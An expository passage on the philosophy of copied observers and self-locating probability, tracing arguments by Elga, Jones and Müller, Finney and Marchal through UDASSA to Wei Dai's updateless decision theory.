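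Clark explained the difference by saying that after a quantum split, it is obvious whom yesterday's question was for and what the right answer would have been, but after a duplication by machine, neither is obvious. This is true, but only because the other copy is nearby and can disagree. If the second machine were at the far edge of the galaxy, the copy in Washington would find yesterday's question just as clear as after a quantum split, although there would still be two copies. It is hard to see why the distance between the copies should determine whether the traveller was uncertain beforehand. Peck avoided the problem by denying that there was uncertainty in either case.

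### After waking, before looking

Clark's objection does not apply to a copy who has woken up in a closed box and not yet opened the door. The question "Which city is outside this box?" has a definite answer that the copy doesn't know. The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* argues that such a copy should consider both possibilities equally likely. His principle of indifference applies to predicaments that are in the same possible world and feel exactly the same to the people in them.

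Elga argues that a copied person should give equal credence to being the original and being the duplicate. In his example, researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. In the morning, neither Al nor the duplicate can tell which of them he is. If Al then learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, Elga thinks this gives him no evidence about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%. That is possible only if Al had given equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate. If he had been 90% sure of being Al, "heads and Al" (0.1 × 0.9) and "tails and duplicate" (0.9 × 0.1) would each have had a probability of 0.09, so the news would have raised his credence in heads from 10% to 50%.

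Jones and Müller point out that probability theory does not forbid this. If the two possibilities were winning and losing a lottery, the same kind of news would be evidence about the coin. So Elga's argument also needs the intuition that identical copies should be treated equally.

Even if Elga is right about the waking copies, it doesn't follow that the traveller is uncertain before the copying. Marchal wrote in 2015 that the traveller can already predict in Helsinki that they will stand in front of a door with no idea which city is behind it. But people can foresee that they will be uncertain without being uncertain yet. In an example of Elga's, O'Leary is locked in the trunk of a car at nine o'clock and knows that he will wake at one and again at two, having forgotten the first time. He knows what time it is at nine, even though he can foresee that he won't know at one. Jones and Müller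 suggest a way to apply Elga's principle earlier. If the traveller expects to be one of the two copies next, and both copies will assign 1/2, the traveller should assign 1/2 now. Clark and Peck would reject the assumption that the traveller expects to be one of the copies next.

### Müller's copied observers

Jones and Müller are mainly interested in where the probabilities could come from. In their simplest experiment, a machine duplicates a woman called Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Classical physics does not determine how likely Freya is to see green, just as it did not fix the weights in the repeated copying, so assigning a value of 1/2 adds something to physics. They agree with Clark that "Freya" is ambiguous from the outside, but still think it makes sense for her to wonder what will happen to her next.

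Their second experiment involves a bet. Freya and a companion, Wigner, go to sleep, and a machine makes many copies of the pair and puts each pair in its own laboratory. A fair coin is tossed in each one. If it lands heads, the machine makes a second copy of that laboratory's Freya, but not of its Wigner. Before anyone sees the coin, a bookmaker offers each person a ticket for 66 cents that pays $1 if their laboratory's coin landed heads. With 1,000 laboratories and 500 heads, the totals are as follows if everyone buys a ticket:

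| | Freyas | Wigners |
|---|---|---|
| In laboratories with heads | 1,000 | 500 |
| In laboratories with tails | 500 | 500 |
| Total paid | $990 | $660 |
| Total won | $1,000 | $500 |
| Overall result | $10 gain | $160 loss |

By Elga's principle, Freya should give tails a probability of 1/3, while Wigner should give it 1/2. An earlier version, in Müller's *Thinking twice inside the box*, copied only Freya and left Wigner outside.

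Suppose that each Freya learns the number of her laboratory before the toss. If the number is irrelevant, she should still assign tails a probability of 1/3, although only one coin now matters to her and Wigner will see the same one. With 99 Freyas after heads instead of two, her probability of tails would fall to 1% while his stayed at 1/2, even though they have the same information and the same theory. Jones and Müller prove that one of three assumptions must be given up: Elga's principle, the rule about irrelevant information, or the rule that Wigner should share Freya's near-certainty if he knows that they have the same theory and knowledge.

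But the bet can't establish that 1/3 is correct, because the table adds the winnings of all the Freyas and so already counts every copy equally. If we average the winnings within each laboratory first, the Freyas lose 16 cents per laboratory, as the Wigners do. Marchal's case of one Washington and nine Moscows raised the same choice between ways of counting.

Jones and Müller also describe a rule that favours future observations that a short program could produce from the person's past ones, however many copies will have them. Suppose that nearly all the beings with Freya's present memories are random fluctuations in a vast universe, about to see nothing but noise. She should expect noise under equal weighting, but under the alternative rule she should expect her ordinary life to continue.

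The paper *Algorithmic idealism* answers Clark's question about what "you" refers to differently, by identifying an agent with the abstract pattern of its present state, which all exact copies share. It then asks which state is likely to come next. It assumes that this likelihood has an objective value, an assumption Clark and Peck would want Müller to justify. In a 2026 talk also called *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller distinguishes public experiments, whose results several people can check, from private ones, whose results perhaps only the participant can observe. He restricts the private results to "speakable" observations and excludes questions such as whether two people experience red in the same way. Marchal's diaries impose much the same restriction, but there is no evidence that Müller got the idea from him. Jones and Müller do not cite Marchal, but they do cite two posts by Eliezer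 Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, about splitting minds.

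## Wei Dai's path from measuring observers to updateless decision theory

Clark and Marchal argued about what a copied traveller should expect. Wei Dai asked what anyone should expect if all possible observers exist, and worked on that question for about ten years. He eventually proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which lets an agent choose sensibly in copying experiments without answering that question.

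### All observer-moments, or only the next ones

List members had two rules for deriving expectations from measure. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments, weighted by their measure. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), you take your present observer-moment as given and reason as if your next one will be a random sample from those that continue it.

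The rules have different implications for survival. If moments at age 40 have a million times the measure of moments at age 150, then under ASSA you should be very surprised to find yourself aged 150. Under RSSA, a 149-year-old considers only moments that continue their present one. If they survive another year in even one rare branch, they should expect to reach 150, because the branches where they die contain no later moments to count. Marchal said in 2007 that RSSA "formally" implies immortality and ASSA doesn't. Jesse Mazer, another member, pointed out that under ASSA your present moment should be typical of your life, so you are unlikely to have many times more years ahead of you than behind you.

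Marchal sided with RSSA because his own argument has the same form. The traveller in Brussels wants to know which experience will follow the present one, and moments that don't continue it are irrelevant. Marchal called comp an "RSSA-like theory", and said the same of quantum mechanics without collapse. But RSSA does not supply the weights of the continuations, and Marchal never managed to find them.

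The split goes back to an exchange in January 1999 between Dai and Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption software. Dai had compared being a particular person to holding a hand of cards. Once you have seen your cards, the odds of getting them can't help you play, but they do help explain why you have them. Finney couldn't make sense of this when applied to single moments of experience. It seemed to mean that his consciousness was in "Hal Finney, 1999" for an instant, then jumped to a slave in ancient Rome, and then to an alien. Dai answered that consciousness neither jumps nor flows forward. Anyone who gives up the illusion of flow should expect only what they are experiencing now, while anyone who keeps it must explain what happens when a stream of experience ends, and expect either nothing or immortality. Dai preferred to give up the flow, at least "on an intellectual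 level", because that was simplest.

### Measuring moments by short programs

ASSA can't be applied without a measure. That same month, Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, asked about a case like Mitra's dummy processor, in which one computer runs an AI program and a second only copies its state after every operation. The second computer adds nothing to the measure of the AI's experiences if consciousness depends on computation, but doubles it if consciousness depends on information. A week later, on 21 January, Dai posted the first description of what members later called UDASSA (universal distribution plus ASSA), according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*.

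UDASSA treats an observer-moment as a string of bits, *x*, such as an encoding of the state of a brain. Its measure is the probability that a universal computer will output *x* when it runs a random program:

m(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* that output *x*

The shortest of these programs contributes the most, so m(*x*) is roughly 2^(−K(*x*)), where K(*x*) is that program's length in bits. *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (1999) suggests imagining all infinite strings of bits, which shows where the powers of two come from. If a description fixes the first *n* bits and the rest don't matter, a fraction 2^(−*n*) of the strings match it.

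That January, Finney noted that a program that counts will eventually print every pattern, including that of any mind. But finding one particular mind in that output takes about as many bits as writing the mind down. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney argues that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that produces a universe like ours and one that picks out the observer. If these parts take *W* and *L* bits, the observer-moment has a measure of about 2^(−(*W*+*L*)).

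Oddly, this means that if one of two people in the same universe takes ten more bits to locate, her moments have about 1/1,024 of the measure of the other's. Issawiki's *UDASSA* points out that a person's measure would then change as they moved around, though they would not feel any less real.

Finney (2005) set out the theory in *UD + ASSA* because Marchal had asked list members to describe their favourite theories. Finney admitted that its central principle, "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", was vague and seemed to allow that you might be a table or the number 3. In April 2011 Paul Christiano, now an AI alignment researcher, independently reached the same idea. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, he proposed that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it. After Dai commented, Christiano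 added a note calling his idea "exactly the same as UDASSA", and he credited Dai with the framework in his next post. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the approach in a long 2021 essay, *Anthropics and the Universal Distribution*, which LessWrong's *UDASSA* lists.

### Choosing for every copy at once

By then Dai had given up UDASSA. The alternative appears as early as February 2001 in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, where Dai (2001) imagined an oracle, a machine without experiences that answers questions to promote some goal. The oracle finds all the instances of itself, in all possible worlds, that are considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if every instance gave that answer. It then gives the answer that best promotes its goal.

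Dai thought that people could do the same. When you bet on a coin that has already landed, some instances of you are in worlds with heads and others are in worlds with tails, and they are indistinguishable "from the first-person perspective". You can ask what would happen if they all bet the same way, without asking how likely it is that your own coin landed heads. Jacques Mallah replied that you still need to know the measure of each kind of instance. He also objected to the phrase "first-person perspective", which he thought meant only considering all instances of a certain class of thoughts.

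Dai didn't hold to this approach consistently. In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) went back to self-sampling and treated two copies as players who might choose differently. In one example, two prisoners with amnesia don't know which of them is which. Each serves one year if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, the defector serves three months and the other ten years. Dai reasoned that a prisoner who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting, so cooperation isn't stable.

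Finney (2002), in *Re: SSA and game theory*, answered that this can't be right if both prisoners run the same deterministic program. The other prisoner then has no more freedom to act differently than "an image in a mirror". The only possible outcomes are one year each or five years each, and one year is better.

Finney extended the point to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, one box contains a small, certain prize, and a predictor puts a large prize in a second, closed box only if it has predicted that you will take the closed box alone. Suppose you are a program, and the predictor runs you until you choose, rewinds you, fills the boxes and runs you again. You can't tell which run you are in, so taking only the closed box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to fill it. Finney thought this might justify taking only that box even for someone who cares only about what their choice causes.

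### The five steps of 2006 and Marchal's reply

In a message of March 2006, Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, described how an ideal agent would make a decision:

1. Identify the mathematical structure that is "me", meaning my current observer-moment.
2. Identify the structures that contain me.
3. Decide which of those I care about.
4. For each option, deduce its consequences in each of the structures I care about.
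5. Take the option whose consequences I prefer overall.

Dai argued that it makes no difference to such an agent whether a structure exists physically or only mathematically. The agent couldn't tell which of the structures containing it were physical, and would have no reason to ignore the others.

Brent Meeker thought this put the agent outside the structure it was supposed to be. Dai replied that the agent is a structure that makes decisions, and that it can't skip the five steps by deducing its own choice. If a method for predicting one's own decisions existed, a program could apply it to itself and then do the opposite.

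Marchal objected to the first step. He wrote that an agent can't identify the structure that is "me" from the first-person view, and can do so from a third-person description "only by guess and chance". This is the same bet the doctor makes on the substitution level. Marchal added that infinitely many structures would contain the agent, so the agent would first have to derive the laws of physics from comp. With those provisos, he accepted the procedure.

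The objection has more force for people than for programs. An AI could have a complete copy of its own code, whereas a person who believes in comp would have to guess theirs. The AI couldn't learn from its code which of its running copies it was, but Dai's procedure doesn't require it to know, because the fourth step covers all the structures the agent cares about, regardless of where it is in them.

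### The ten-sided die

In September 2007, Dai explained what was wrong with ASSA using a thought experiment in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai 2007). A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer from which you can't escape. He throws a fair die with sides numbered 0 to 9, and if it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. He then asks whether the die landed on 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your spouse and children. All the copies run identically, so they must all give the same answer.

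Across the ten equally likely outcomes there are 100 instances of you, 91 after a 0 and one after each of the other numbers. Under ASSA, the probability that the die landed on 0 is therefore 91/100. But if you answer "not 0", your family gets support in nine of the ten outcomes. Dai would answer "not 0", because the number of copies doesn't affect the family.

Stathis Papaioannou replied that this depends on the family being outside the part of the world that the scientist duplicates. The problem would change if he duplicated them too, or if you cared only about a reward for yourself. Suppose that each copy who answers correctly gets a separate reward:

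| Answer | Chance that the family gets support | Expected number of rewarded copies |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | 1/10 | 9.1 |
| "not 0" | 9/10 | 0.9 |

The best answer is now "0" if you want as many rewarded copies as possible. If you care instead about the proportion of copies rewarded, "not 0" is still better, by nine to one. The result of Freya's bet also depended on whether you add or average.

Papaioannou saw a gap here between the first-person and third-person points of view, and compared it to quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which the person at risk can observe only the outcomes they survive, as in Levy's example of the damp explosive. Marchal agreed and called the point important.

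Finney thought the 91% probability would be very convincing if the copies ran for hours or days and became 91 different people. He agreed that you should still ignore it when choosing, so he suspected the example didn't show whether the probability was correct. Dai replied that if we end up ignoring the probability, there is no reason to calculate it.

In *Re: copying related probability question*, Finney (1997) had already shown how to keep both. He considered a bet on a coin in which heads leads to two copies, who have to share the winnings. He argued that the chance of heads is subjectively 2/3, but that one should bet as if it were 1/2, because copying also divides the returns. In Dai's example, the 91 copies share a single benefit to the family. Dividing it among them gives 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 for "0" and 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 for "not 0", the same nine-to-one ratio that Dai found. The die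 example therefore shows that an agent can make the right choice without knowing what to expect, but not that 91% is the wrong thing to expect.

In a companion message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) rejected the universal distribution as well. There are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own version of the distribution, and Dai saw no reason to prefer one. Finney had been reassured that any two versions differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large. The distribution also gives zero probability to anything that no program can produce, such as a device that can tell whether any given program will stop. In 2005, in *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai had proposed measuring objects by the length of their descriptions in set theory instead, but this requires choosing a set theory.

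Dai concluded that no objective measure was needed. The weights on outcomes could express how much the agent cares about each, much as Greaves had proposed for Everett's branches. Marchal wrote that he "roughly" agreed.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai published the resulting theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Most decision theories have an agent first update its beliefs on what it has observed and then choose the best action. LessWrong's article on UDT explains that Dai's first version leaves out the update. An agent that observes *x* chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

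the sum over all worlds *w* of P(*w*) × U(*w*, if my program responds to *x* with *a*)

P(*w*) is the weight the agent gave to each world before observing anything, and U is how much the agent values the result. In the die experiment, each outcome keeps its weight of 1/10, and the number of copies matters only if it affects U.

Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", also from 2009, shows what is unusual about this. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails will refuse, since it can no longer gain anything by paying. But agents who pay gain an average of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 over the two outcomes, so a UDT agent pays.

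In February 2010 Dai corrected a flaw in the first version. Suppose that someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but will pay nothing unless it would have made the same choice after the opposite result. The first version evaluates its response to heads separately from its response to tails. If it starts out believing that it would choose $10 after tails, it will also choose $10 after heads. The corrected version, UDT 1.1, evaluates complete policies, which specify an action for every possible observation:

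choose the policy π with the highest sum over all worlds *w* of P(*w*) × U(*w*, if I follow π), then do what π prescribes for *x*

"Always take $20" is the best policy, so the agent takes $20. Neither version is a complete theory. An agent has to work out what would follow if its program gave a certain output, including outputs it will not give, and nobody has fully formalised that reasoning.

The usual objection is that UDT turns questions about expectation into questions about values. Issawiki notes that UDT gives no probability in such puzzles, only a decision once someone has specified a bet and a selfish, altruistic or other utility function. Dai accepts this description. But a traveller about to leave for Washington and Moscow may have nothing to bet on and still wonder what they will see. A UDT agent can work out which diaries will exist and how much it cares about each owner. Clark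 and Marchal would still disagree about whether that leaves anything out.

### Credit, and a later pair of terms

Dai introduced UDT as a synthesis of ideas from LessWrong and "a few of my own". Elsewhere Dai connected it to the list, calling the 2006 message "proto-UDT" and telling Christiano that UDASSA had been "my main approach" to such problems before UDT. According to Timelines Wiki, Dai thought Finney's ideas of July 2002 came "pretty close" to some of those behind Yudkowsky's closely related timeless decision theory.

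No such credit to Marchal has turned up. He did correspond with Dai, answering his question about the two computers within a day in *amoeba, decision and consciousness* (1999) and replying to him again in 2006 and 2007. But Marchal's main criticism in 2006 was that an agent can't identify itself, and UDT still has the agent model itself as an algorithm. Dai's use of "first-person perspective" in 2001 isn't evidence of borrowing either, since the phrase is ordinary English.

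*0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2024, uses a similar pair of terms, abbreviated "0P" and "1P". A 0P statement is true or false of a whole world, so everyone in that world should agree about it. A 1P statement, such as "my sensor sees red", is "Here" or "Absent" for whoever is reasoning. In a world with three identical robots, a robot could know every 0P fact and still not know whether its own sensor was about to detect red.

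The author describes the combination as original, as far as they know, and names Scott Garrabrant and the philosopher David Kaplan as having had similar ideas, but not Marchal. Christiano's rediscovery of UDASSA shows that people working on the same puzzles can reach the same idea separately. The terms also don't match exactly, since 0P statements match the view of Tegmark's bird, not that of Marchal's outside observer. The author also suggests that people have both 0P and 1P preferences, which would fit the die experiment. Wanting your family to have support is a preference about the world, and wanting to receive a reward yourself is a preference about your experience. Commenters on LessWrong were still linking to the post in July and November 2025.

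Dai joined the discussion under the post with an old puzzle. A machine copies you, then shows "O" to the original and "C" to the copy. It then copies the copy, and the three people see "OO", "CO" and "CC". What probability should you give each of these beforehand? The author looked for the observers who would remember the present moment, weighted them equally, and repeated this after the second copying. This method, RSSA with equal weights, gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

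Dai then supposed that the machine makes 999 copies in the first round, shows them all "C", and deletes all but one of them before continuing. The same three people exist at the end, but the probability of "OO" falls from 1/2 to 1/1,000. If seeing "OO" were unpleasant, you would pay to have the machine make and delete the extra copies, which seems pointless from the outside. Dai still advised against dismissing the author's method too quickly, because every other approach Dai knew of had problems too.
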